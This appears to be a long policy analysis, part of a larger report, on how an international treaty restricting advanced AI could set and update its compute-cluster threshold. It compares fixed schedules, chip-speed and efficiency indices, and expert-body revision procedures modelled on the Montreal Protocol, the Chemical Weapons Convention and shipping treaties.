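The obvious remedy is to schedule only a few steps. BIS set no caps beyond 2027 because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. Ending the schedule after three years would lose little, because a threshold that kept pace with methods improving 3× a year would be below one H100 by then. A longer schedule makes sense only if restrictions on research succeed in slowing that improvement. If methods improved by 20% a year, the threshold would fall from 16 H100s to 9.3 after three years and to 2.6 after ten. The Montreal Protocol could set phase-out dates for ozone-damaging chemicals years ahead for roughly the same reason, since what its negotiators had to predict was changing slowly.

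Scheduled reviews would let the parties correct a bad forecast sooner. CSIS suggested revising the American caps every year, partly to reassure countries that feared the United States was deliberately leaving them behind. In a treaty, however, a yearly review could bring back the yearly bargaining that the schedule was meant to avoid. To prevent this, the next scheduled step should take effect on time even if the review ends without agreement.

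After the final step, the parties need another default. Under the specimen clause the threshold stays at 2, so a government that wants weaker limits can refuse every proposal while better training methods make the threshold less effective. If the halving continued instead, that government would have to negotiate, but a deadlock would burden ordinary owners. At their past rate of improvement, new gaming cards would cross the falling threshold after about four years, compared with six and a half if it stayed at 2.

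The whole treaty could also expire unless the parties renewed it. Expiry would put pressure on both sides to agree, and it would give a dissatisfied government a reason to wait for the end date instead of withdrawing early. But if the talks failed, the parties would lose the inspections and the register of chips along with the threshold. An expiry date that applied only to the schedule would avoid this. The diffusion rule had a similar arrangement for countries. Once a country had used up its cap, officials would refuse further licences until they set a new one, so the buyers who wanted more chips had the strongest reason to ask for a review.

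## Could the threshold follow a reference chip automatically?

A treaty could include a formula that ties the hardware threshold to a public measure of progress, such as the speed of the best AI chip on sale, instead of to a forecast. The threshold would then move without another meeting. This works well for faster chips, but better training methods are the bigger problem, and the simplest formula makes that problem worse.

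### The H100 as a unit and as an index

A reference chip can serve as a fixed unit or as a moving index. The MIRI draft uses the H100 as a fixed unit. An H100-equivalent is 989 TFLOP/s and will remain so after the chip is obsolete. Scher and colleagues call the chip a "fine and precedented measuring stick", and nothing in their text raises the limit when NVIDIA releases a faster one. A unit doesn't have to be up to date. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, yet Epoch AI still used it to measure the world's AI computing capacity.

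A moving index would set the limit at a multiple of whichever chip is currently the best:

limit = k × R(t)

The limit in year t would be k × R(t), where R(t) is the speed of the best chip on sale that year and k is a multiple that negotiators choose. With k = 16, the limit would have been 16 H100-equivalents while the H100 was the best chip and 40 once the Blackwell Ultra went on sale. A fixed limit and a moving one could both be worded as "sixteen times the reference chip", so a treaty has to say whether that chip is always the H100 or its latest successor.

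The moving index keeps the limit from covering hardware it was not meant to cover. A laboratory that replaces an eight-chip server with eight of the newest chips always stays at half the limit. Gaming cards have become about 32% faster each year. If the best AI chip doubles in speed every two years, or about 41% a year, gaming cards fall further behind the limit.

However, a limit that follows the reference chip erodes faster than a constant one. If the chip's performance doubles every two years, the limit rises about 1.41× a year. If training methods also improve 3× a year, the capability of the largest undeclared cluster grows 1.41 × 3 ≈ 4.2× a year, compared with 3× under a constant limit. Capability here means the compute that would have been needed at signing to match the cluster's training run.

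### Correcting for better methods

Let E(t) be the total efficiency gain since signing. At 3× a year, E is 1 at the start, 3 after one year and 9 after two. In a given time, a cluster exactly at the limit can match a training run proportional to the limit multiplied by E. Under the simple index that product is k × R(t) × E(t), so a cheat benefits from both kinds of progress. Dividing the limit by E removes one of them:

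limit = k × R(t) / E(t)

The cluster's capability is now proportional to k × R(t), which still grows by 1.4× a year. To keep it constant, negotiators would have to leave chip speed out of the formula as well and set the limit at 16 / E(t), which is the N(t) from the discussion of which way the threshold should move. The table compares the rules after three years, for a model that sixteen H100s would need two years to train at the time of signing.

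| Rule | Limit after three years, in H100-equivalents | Time to train the model at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / E | 0.6 | 2 years |
| 16 × R / E | 1.7 | 8.5 months |
| 16, constant | 16 | 27 days |
| 16 × R | 45 | 10 days |

Keeping R in the formula helps owners of ordinary machines, because a single gaming card would cross the limit after about 3.8 years instead of 2.8. But it would also let a cheat finish in 8.5 months instead of two years. If the treaty exists to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach, the extra year does not justify the faster cheating. Keeping R would make more sense for governments that could not find very small clusters anyway.

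### Why nobody can look up E

A chip's speed is listed on its data sheet, but E has to be estimated. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3× to 60× a year. After one year, the formula would put the limit at 7.5 H100-equivalents using the lowest estimate and at 0.4, barely more than one gaming card, using the highest. Whoever chose the estimate would influence the threshold more than the negotiators who chose k.

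Even the definition of progress in algorithms is open to dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in the computation needed for a given capability from the rise in capability for a given amount of computation. The formula requires the first measure. Researchers observe it by looking for newer models that match older ones with less computation, so they need a steady supply of new models and must know how much computation was used to train them.

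A proposal for American reporting rules faced the same difficulty. The executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The proposal was to adjust that threshold for efficiency. Regulators would decide what level of ability 10^26 FLOP produces with standard methods, and a company with better methods would have to report any run that reached this level with less computation. Regulators would need to predict how much computation each level of ability takes, agree on what counts as a standard method, and revise that baseline as advanced methods became standard.

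The adjustment also depends on information that developers prefer to keep secret. A company with an unusually good method has an incentive to describe it as ordinary. The problem is worse for a hardware threshold, because the owner of a cluster may rent it to customers without knowing their methods.

The MIRI draft would give its technical body some data on algorithmic progress. Inspectors would see every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty provides for evaluations of the resulting models. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the body "(somewhat) up to date." But declared runs may use only approved techniques, and the people the threshold is meant to catch may be using others, whose progress the data would not show.

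### Tying the limit to the largest training run

An index could avoid E by following AI models instead of chips. The law would then cover any model within some distance of the largest training run so far. *Frontier AI* calls this a relative threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models it would cover. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much computation.

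For comparison, they forecast the number of models above absolute thresholds. The total above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 10^26 FLOP it rises from none to 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. These totals accumulate, whereas the forecasts for the relative threshold count only each year's new models. Subtracting each year's median total from the next puts them on roughly the same footing:

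| New models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The last row would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but its intervals are wide, running from 6 to 35 models. The forecast assumes that total AI computation grows about 4.1× a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small runs as they did from 2017 to 2023. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the real counts all fell within the 90% intervals, sometimes near the edge. Their database covers only notable models, so it probably misses more of the smaller ones.

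Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense for a law under which the few leading developers report what they are doing. For a treaty against superintelligence, absolute ability matters, and a relative threshold would exempt what had been the most dangerous model as soon as somebody trained one more than ten times larger.

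The hardware version would set the limit at a fraction of the largest AI cluster. Leading clusters double in performance about every nine months, so the limit would rise 2.5× a year. One company could also raise it for everyone by building an enormous data centre.

### Dollars and sales figures

The threshold could also be tied to training cost. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million. The two amounts were close at the time. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70–100 million. But the gap widens as chips improve, because performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year. After three years at that rate, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $30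 million. If the rule covered only models that met both conditions, it would loosen each year as more runs above 10^26 FLOP fell below $100 million. If either condition were enough, the FLOP threshold would still cover those runs.

A dollar limit usefully exempts people with small budgets, whatever chips they buy, but it depends on prices that a treaty would itself affect. If governments restricted chip production, prices would rise, and a $500,000 limit would cover smaller clusters than before, even if no one had decided to tighten it. Companies that design chips for their own data centres may have no market price to report, and a government could sell chips to a favoured laboratory at a discount.

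The United States adopted an index based on sales in January 2026, in its rule on exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China. For each model of chip, exports to China may not exceed half of all the units ever sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from a Washington think tank, works out the result. NVIDIA had sold about 2 million H200s, of which perhaps 85% went to American customers:

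2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X, the other chip that CNAS expected officials to approve, brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. The total would reach 2.3 million if officials approved every type of chip that meets the rule's technical conditions. The percentage is the same in each case, so the totals differ because of which chips are eligible.

Analysts disagreed about whether the index was still moving. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, expects the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off as American buyers move to newer models. CNAS thinks American purchases have mostly levelled off already. Outsiders have to infer sales of each model. Epoch AI, for example, starts from NVIDIA's revenue and divides it among models using prices and the company's remarks to investors. The exporter knows the real figures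 and has to supply them to the government, but it profits from a higher cap. It could also raise the cap without misreporting, by selling more H200s in America, since every two additional sales there permit one more to China.

The H200 rule limits how many chips a country receives, not the size of a cluster. A treaty could take a similar approach by tying its hardware threshold to the computing power sold worldwide each quarter, but that quantity has grown about 2.5× a year. The table compares the indices, assuming training methods improve 3× a year.

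| Limit tied to | Change in the limit per year | Growth in what an undeclared cluster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unit | none | 3× |
| Speed of the best chip | 1.4× | 4.2× |
| A sum in dollars | 1.5× | 4.5× |
| Largest cluster, or computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× | 7.5× |
| Largest training run | 5× | 15× |
| Chip speed divided by efficiency | 0.47× | 1.4× |

Every index that is easy to observe performs worse than leaving the threshold alone.

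### Which chip, and whose figures?

If the parties still want to index the threshold to chip speed, they need to define "the best chip on sale", which is difficult. A chip on sale in the United States may be illegal to export to China. A company may keep its fastest chip for its own data centres rather than sell it. It also isn't obvious what counts as one chip. NVIDIA's B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in a single package. The package is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but each piece is only about 10% faster. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, and counting it as the best chip would raise the limit sharply.

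Number formats can change the index even more. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 4.5 times the H100's speed in its own fastest format and 9 times its 16-bit speed. With k = 16, the treaty's limit could be 35, 73 or 146 H100-equivalents, depending on which speeds the drafters compare. Total Processing Performance (TPP) adjusts for bit length, which removes most of this variation, and by TPP the B200 equals 2.3 H100s. Some variation remains, however, because the newer GB300 equals 3.8 H100s by TPP but 2.5 by 16-bit speed.

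Memory needs its own index because chips can gain memory without gaining speed. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If the MIRI draft indexed its speed limit to the B200, which has 180 gigabytes, and left its memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the new speed limit would allow 16 B200s but the memory limit would still allow only seven.

Chipmakers would have both the motive and the means to raise R. Their customers would rather avoid inspections, so a higher limit would help sales. A manufacturer could release a very fast, very expensive model in tiny numbers, put more silicon into each package, or advertise performance in the number format that gives the highest figure. Even independent databases rely on the makers' own figures, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* does for computing performance. NVIDIA showed with the H20 how precisely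 it can design a chip around a rule. Testing chips would catch false figures, but not a real chip made mainly to raise R.

### Adding up unlike chips

A cluster may contain several kinds of chip, so the treaty also needs conversion rates between them. If a B200 counts as 2.2 H100s, a laboratory with five B200s and four H100s has 15 H100-equivalents and is exempt. If a B200 counts as 4.5, the same laboratory has 26.5 and must declare the cluster.

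Companies would face the same problem under a scheme that Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in November 2026 in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would disclose what share of their computing power goes into making AI more capable, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. A company might use NVIDIA's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, so it would convert the hours on each into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, a step covered in an appendix. Companies would have to publish their conversion ratios with each disclosure, which would stop them from quietly giving a low weight to the chips they use for research. In a treaty, the ratios would have to be the same for everyone, because they determine who has duties.

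No single ratio is right for every kind of work. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink an American advantage in computing power to between 6.7× and 1.2×, depending partly on Chinese demand and partly on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips for running finished models by their speed, their memory and the links between chips. On this index, capacity grew 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× in 8-bit speed, so an average unit of rated speed became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents.

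Unusual designs may not fit either scheme. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into their processors, so the usual figure for memory speed, which measures separate memory chips, leaves out this built-in memory. It also argues that an operation does more work on some designs than on others, so their FLOP/s figures aren't directly comparable.

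### When the treaty stops its own index

The MIRI draft restricts chip design, so under most of these indices R would soon stop changing, and the index would work exactly like a fixed unit. But if a country outside the treaty released a faster chip and the formula counted it, the limit would rise for every party without any of them having agreed.

The largest training run would be no more useful as a reference, because the record is far above the level at which the draft bans training, so nobody could lawfully break it. Chip sales would depend on politics. The draft allows its Executive Council to limit yearly chip production to replacements and "modest expansion", so the Council would also be setting the threshold when it voted on production.

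E is harder to index. If the restrictions on research worked perfectly, E would stay at 1 and the threshold at 16. E would rise only if the restrictions failed, and the people responsible would be hiding their work, so an automatic formula would show no change when one was most urgent. Indexing is better suited to an agreement like Plan A, under which companies continue to develop AI slowly and publish their research, because governments could see both the new chips and the new methods.

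### Baskets, rebasing and bounds

Economists use a basket of goods to keep odd movements in a single price from distorting a price index, and a treaty could do the same with chips. If R were the average speed of five leading chips from different makers, doubling the speed of one chip that started at the average would raise R by 20%. If R were the median, it might not change at all. Weighting the chips by sales would give little influence to those that hardly anyone buys, but it requires reliable sales figures. The MIRI draft would produce them, since it tracks new AI chips from the factory onwards. A basket would not help if the whole industry adopted a new number format together.

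Rebasing means keeping one chip as the reference for several years and then replacing it. Li's index already uses a newer base, NVIDIA's GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Between replacements, owners would know whether they were over the limit, and makers could not move it. But if chips double in speed every two years and the parties rebase every four, the limit quadruples all at once. Everyone would know the date in advance, so lobbying over the choice of chip would concentrate around it. Somebody would also have to choose the chip, which gives up much of the advantage of an automatic rule.

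Bounds limit the damage from a bad measurement. The treaty might set the threshold at k × R / E but never let it exceed 16 H100-equivalents, fall below 2, or drop by more than half in a year. An estimate of 60× would then lower the threshold from 16 to 8 in the first year instead of to 0.4. The upper bound has little effect on safety or convenience while methods improve 3× a year, because the formula is already lowering the threshold. But if research restrictions slowed that improvement while chips kept getting faster, the formula alone would raise the threshold and let undeclared clusters grow. The upper bound would prevent this.

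The limit on yearly change is harder to choose. If methods improve 3× a year, the formula calls for a drop of more than half every year, so under a limit of one halving a year the threshold goes from 16 to 8, 4 and 2 whatever the exact value of E. The index would be more complicated than the fixed schedule in the previous section but produce the same thresholds. A looser limit that let the threshold fall to a tenth in a year would leave room to respond to a sudden invention, but it would also let a mistaken estimate of E take the threshold from 16 to the lower bound of 2 within a year. The treaty would then cover sixteen-chip clusters, eight-chip servers and sets of three H100s.

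## Could an expert body revise the threshold?

A technical body could revise the threshold whenever the evidence changed. Unlike a schedule, it could respond to an invention nobody had forecast. It could also decide that the treaty was measuring the wrong thing, which a formula cannot do. But governments rarely let experts bind them for long, so the body's value depends mostly on who can overrule it and how quickly.

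### The procedure in the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and employs specialists under a Director-General. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, oversees the Technical Body.

A revision would normally start with tests. When a developer trains a model within the legal limits, the technical body may require evaluations by its own officials. Scher and colleagues want these tests to show how much ability a given amount of computation now produces, and whether the training thresholds, the cluster size or the research restrictions need to change. The officials would also look for new ways to get better results from old models without further training, such as better prompting methods.

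If the tests reveal a problem, the Director-General proposes a new value. The draft is slightly inconsistent about the next step, because one article has the technical body propose changes and another has it make them. Under both articles, either the United States or China can veto the change.

If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the cluster size, the training thresholds or the limits on research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either government can refuse.

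The Council must also hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties. Scher and colleagues chose three years, rather than the five used for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because AI changes quickly, and they add that even three may be too long. Parties outside the Council can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them.

### What thirty days can achieve

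The emergency power would be fast enough for most sudden inventions, because the Director-General could act on the day the news arrived. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. If somebody invented a method that saved as much computation as the transformer did, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 100 days by Ho's estimate of the saving (7.2×), or in nine and a half days by Gundlach's (77×). A Council that took two weeks to meet could stop the 100-day run before it finished, but not the shorter one.

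The draft is less clear about what owners would have to do during those 30 days. It gives governments 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to collect covered clusters, but sets no timetable for clusters that a later revision brings in. Moving chips also requires 14 days' notice. If the Director-General lowered the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 4, a laboratory with one eight-chip server might still be arranging the move when the change lapsed.

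A realistic emergency order would therefore tell owners to declare their hardware, and perhaps to switch it off, but would not require them to move it until the Council had decided. The declarations would remain useful even if the Council let the order lapse, because the technical body would know where the smaller clusters were, and under the draft it must share all its information with both the United States and China.

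Negotiators would need to tighten the wording in at least two places. The draft gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so a member might be able to cancel a 30-day emergency order on its first day. The draft also doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31, which could make a temporary power permanent. A better clause would protect an emergency order from a veto for the full 30 days and allow a second order only on new evidence.

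The prospect of reappointment could also influence the Director-General's decisions. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and may renew the appointment once. Appointments need consensus, so either government could block a second term if an emergency order angered it. A single, longer term would reduce the pressure to stay acceptable to both.

### Does the veto protect the threshold?

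Scher and colleagues claim that their agreement can withstand short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, because the Council can relax them only by consensus. This is partly right. The United States and China would each need the other's agreement to raise the limit of 16, even if chipmakers were pressing the American government to raise it. By contrast, the United States could raise its old export limits on computers by itself, and it raised them almost a thousandfold in ten years.

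A fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve, so a government that wanted weaker rules could get them by vetoing every proposal to lower the threshold, without persuading anyone to raise it. If training methods improved 3× a year, a model that would take sixteen H100s two years to train at signing would take them 27 days by the first review conference.

A lasting reduction in the threshold therefore needs the same consensus as a lasting increase, although erosion makes reductions much more urgent. The consequences of deadlock depend on how well the research restrictions work. If they limited improvements in training methods to 10% a year, a year of deadlock would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 16 to 17.6, and MIRI's claim would be about right. But if a government were secretly developing better methods, it could also veto the response.

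An earlier version of the idea has no veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the Director-General the same 30-day power but puts 15 countries on the council. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's parties elect the other ten. If the members cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those voting. If only the minimum of ten members attended and all of them voted, six votes would be enough.

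Majority voting would make the threshold much easier to tighten but equally easy to loosen, so a shift in opinion among a few elected members could undo years of caution. It would also let other countries outvote both the United States and China, which neither is likely to accept. Scher and colleagues give these two countries control because no agreement could work without them.

A treaty could keep the two-member Council but make it easier to tighten the threshold than to loosen it. Loosening would still need both votes, while a tightening proposed by the technical body would stand unless both members objected. If each government had an independent 10% chance of opposing any given tightening, the chance that it would stand would rise from 81% to 99%. As with a schedule, a single veto could no longer block tightening, but the experts would choose each value when it was needed instead of years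 in advance. The drawback is that either government might have to obey a tighter limit that only its rival and the technical body supported.

### MIRI revises its own definition

MIRI has already revised its own hardware threshold once. It added the memory limit in April 2026, after a review of research on distributed training and simulations, because the speed limit alone left some illegal training spread across many sites too hard to detect.

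The number 16 stayed the same, but the definition now covers some clusters that used to be exempt. Neither a schedule of future speed limits nor an index tied to the speed of the best chip could have made this change, because both rely on speed being the right thing to measure. This is probably the best argument for giving experts power over the definition as well as the number.

The episode is weaker evidence that a treaty body could act as quickly. MIRI made the change about five months after publishing the draft and needed nobody else's agreement. It announced the new definition before publishing the full research report, and its simulations extended published results to larger scales that nobody had tried. Governments would want to check such evidence before taking on new duties based on it. Under MIRI's own rules, either the United States or China could have blocked the memory limit.

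### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

Under some existing treaties, governments accept later technical changes without ratifying each one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties assess the limits at least every four years and decide on any changes themselves, with advice from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics.

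Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can use these assessments to change the amounts and dates for chemicals it already covers. They must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it and try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. An amendment published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) requires that majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The original rule required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more influence.

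The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, according to the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The parties used this power in Vienna in December 1995 to tighten the limit on HCFCs, chemicals that manufacturers had introduced as less harmful substitutes for the worst ozone-depleting gases. Each country's HCFC allowance includes a percentage of its past consumption of those older gases. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the parties cut this percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 on the basis of the expert assessments. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote. UNEP's *Adjustments to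 the Montreal Protocol* lists other adjustments from 1990, 1992 and 1997.

Two features of this simplified procedure limit how far an AI treaty could copy it. A two-thirds majority makes a difference only if many countries vote, since on a council of two it still requires both. The procedure also covers only chemicals already in the Protocol, and adding a new one requires an amendment that countries must ratify. By analogy, lowering a cluster limit from 16 to 8 would be an adjustment, but adding a memory limit might count as an amendment. A treaty that copied the Montreal rules exactly could therefore have made MIRI's April 2026 change very slow.

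The parties to the ozone treaty also had an easier task than the parties to an AI treaty would, because chemical companies could develop substitutes for the restricted chemicals, while nobody sells a substitute for computing power. When the ozone limits tightened, the companies' customers often switched to another product.

### Adding to the list of banned chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1, which is part of its annex on chemicals. All changes to this annex, including new items, follow a simplified procedure that is shorter than the one for amending the main text. An amendment to the main text needs a conference at which no country votes against it, followed by ratification.

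The Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XV sets a time limit for each step. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, must evaluate a proposal's consequences within 60 days of receiving it. The organisation's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. If any country objects, a conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, the same wait that the US Congress imposed in 1997 on one of its computer export thresholds.

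The parties first used this procedure on the annex after an attacker poisoned people with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The OPCW's laboratory results confirmed that the chemical was not on its lists. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October 2018. The Director-General evaluated the proposal in 59 days, and the Council recommended it on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the three countries submitted it.

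Then a country objected, so the proposal had to wait for the next annual conference. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia opposed the plan at first but changed its position after the other parties accepted a Russian proposal to add different chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no country would need to ratify them. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

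The process took 600 days from proposal to entry into force, and would still have taken about a year without the objection. If training methods improve 3× a year, they would improve about sixfold in 600 days. The evidence was also unusually concrete, because the chemical had already killed someone. A technical body for AI would normally have to argue for a lower threshold before any harm had occurred.

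Russia's change of position shows how a supposedly technical decision can turn into a bargain. Bargaining can sometimes help. If China disliked a lower cluster threshold, for example, the United States might win its support by accepting an exemption for medical computing. But such trades take time, and they can reward a government for blocking a change it doesn't much mind.

### Silence as consent in shipping treaties

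Under older shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, such as two-thirds, had formally accepted it. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, explains that this caused long delays. It therefore devised the "tacit acceptance" procedure that shipping treaties now use, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first.

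The main safety treaty for ships, known as SOLAS, uses this method for its technical rules. According to the treaty text on the legal database i-law, governments normally have two years to object to an amendment, though a two-thirds majority of those voting in the IMO's safety committee can set a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted and takes effect six months later, except for the governments that objected.

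The IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* includes a SOLAS amendment that requires new container ships and bulk carriers of at least 3,000 gross tonnes to carry devices that measure how far the ship is leaning. The amendment applies only to ships built on or after 1 January 2026, so the owners of existing ships have little reason to object.

An AI treaty could borrow the rule that silence counts as acceptance, but not the exemption for individual countries that object. A safety rule still protects the crews of the countries that accept it, even if a few others don't. But if one large country rejected a lower hardware threshold and was exempt from it, the others would have little reason to accept it.

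The tonnage rule would also work differently for chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States. The dataset is only a sample, but if that share is even roughly right, letting the owners of half the world's computing power block a change would give a veto to the United States but not to China.

The table compares the treaty procedures. The last column assumes that training methods improve 3× a year.

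| Procedure | What can stop a change | Time to take effect | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI emergency order | Unclear during the first 30 days | Immediate | None |
| Montreal adjustment | More than a third of votes, or half of either group of countries | At least 12 months from the proposal | 3× |
| Chemical weapons list, no objection | One objection sends it to the conference | About 12 months from the proposal | 3× |
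| Chemical weapons list, 2018–2020 | More than a third of votes at the conference | 20 months from the proposal | 6× |
| SOLAS amendment, normal period | More than a third of governments, or half of world tonnage | 30 months from the start of the objection period | 16× |

Governments can change most of these waiting periods. The Montreal parties can set another date in their decision, and the chemical weapons conference can do the same. Governments chose long periods because factories and shipyards need time to adapt. Declaring an existing cluster takes days, so an AI treaty could use the same voting rules with much shorter deadlines.

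### AI laws that officials can update

Lawmakers have faced the same problem with training thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

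The Commission makes such a change through a "delegated act". The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, can block the act within three months and extend that period by another three. If neither blocks it, the change becomes law without new legislation. Training methods improving at 3× a year would gain about 1.3× in three months. This review is much faster than any of the treaty procedures except an emergency order, but officials also need time beforehand to gather evidence and draft the act.

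Officials who have the power to update a threshold may not use it. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a study by Erben and colleagues on training-compute thresholds, and the Commission's guidelines of that July kept the figure of 10^25. Leaving the threshold unchanged has a different effect here than it would in a treaty. As developers build larger models, the threshold covers more of them, so companies have a reason to ask the Commission to raise it. Meanwhile, better methods make models below the threshold more capable.

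The AI Act deals with some of those smaller models individually. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, with or without a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. A treaty body with similar powers could order the inspection of one suspicious eight-chip cluster without lowering the threshold for every university. But it would first have to know about the cluster, and hidden chips are much harder to identify than developers.

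California gives its experts less power. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature. The legislature can ignore the advice, and the threshold stays the same unless legislators pass a new law.

A model bill by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, goes furthest. It would let the head of a new federal agency change any of the bill's technical thresholds, including the definition of a "major AI hardware cluster". Changes would be meant to keep protecting against major security risks as technology advances, for example when algorithms become more efficient. The agency would follow the normal American rulemaking procedure, which requires public notice and comment. This is the closest domestic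 equivalent to an expert body that revises a hardware threshold. Congress could take the power back by passing a law, but governments would find it harder to take the same power back from an international body.

### Who the experts would be

One objection is that the industry would capture the technical body. Most of the people who best understand training methods work for AI companies or used to, and chipmakers know the most about future chips. Officials who depend on them for information may come to share their views, or may hope to work for them later. The American officials who raised the old computer limits relied on manufacturers for information.

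A body that excluded everyone with industry experience could not judge the evidence. The Montreal Protocol's panels include industry specialists, who know whether a substitute will work, but the parties make the final decision. An AI treaty could do the same. It could also require experts to disclose their financial interests, ban them from working for a regulated company for some years after they serve, and require the body to publish its reasons for each recommendation. These rules wouldn't remove conflicts of interest, but they would make it harder for a company to influence a decision unnoticed.

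Capture could also push the threshold down. A body staffed mainly by people who fear superintelligence might treat every uncertain result as a reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk that "overzealous actors" could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit, and they see careful review as a protection. Under their draft, a veto would stop such a change within 30 days. Without that veto, it would be more important to choose experts with different views.

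### Decisions based on secret evidence

The technical body would need to know about efficient training methods, which developers prefer to keep secret. Their governments might also object to revealing them, because the draft requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Each of the two governments would therefore learn of the other's discoveries, which gives both a reason to withhold their best methods from the body.

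Even an honest body would struggle to explain its decisions. Suppose it learned that a new method let four H100s do the work of sixteen. Publishing the method would justify a lower threshold, but it would also teach the method to anyone with four H100s. If the body published nothing, chip owners and smaller countries would have to accept new duties on trust. The evidence might also come from one side's spies, and the other side could dismiss it as invented.

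The draft allows some disclosure. The technical body may give governments summaries of its test results, and the Director-General may release details to governments or the public if this could be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, publishes detailed reports even though its staff must keep industrial secrets. The AI body could likewise publish its estimate of efficiency gains, with an uncertainty range, and keep the method secret.

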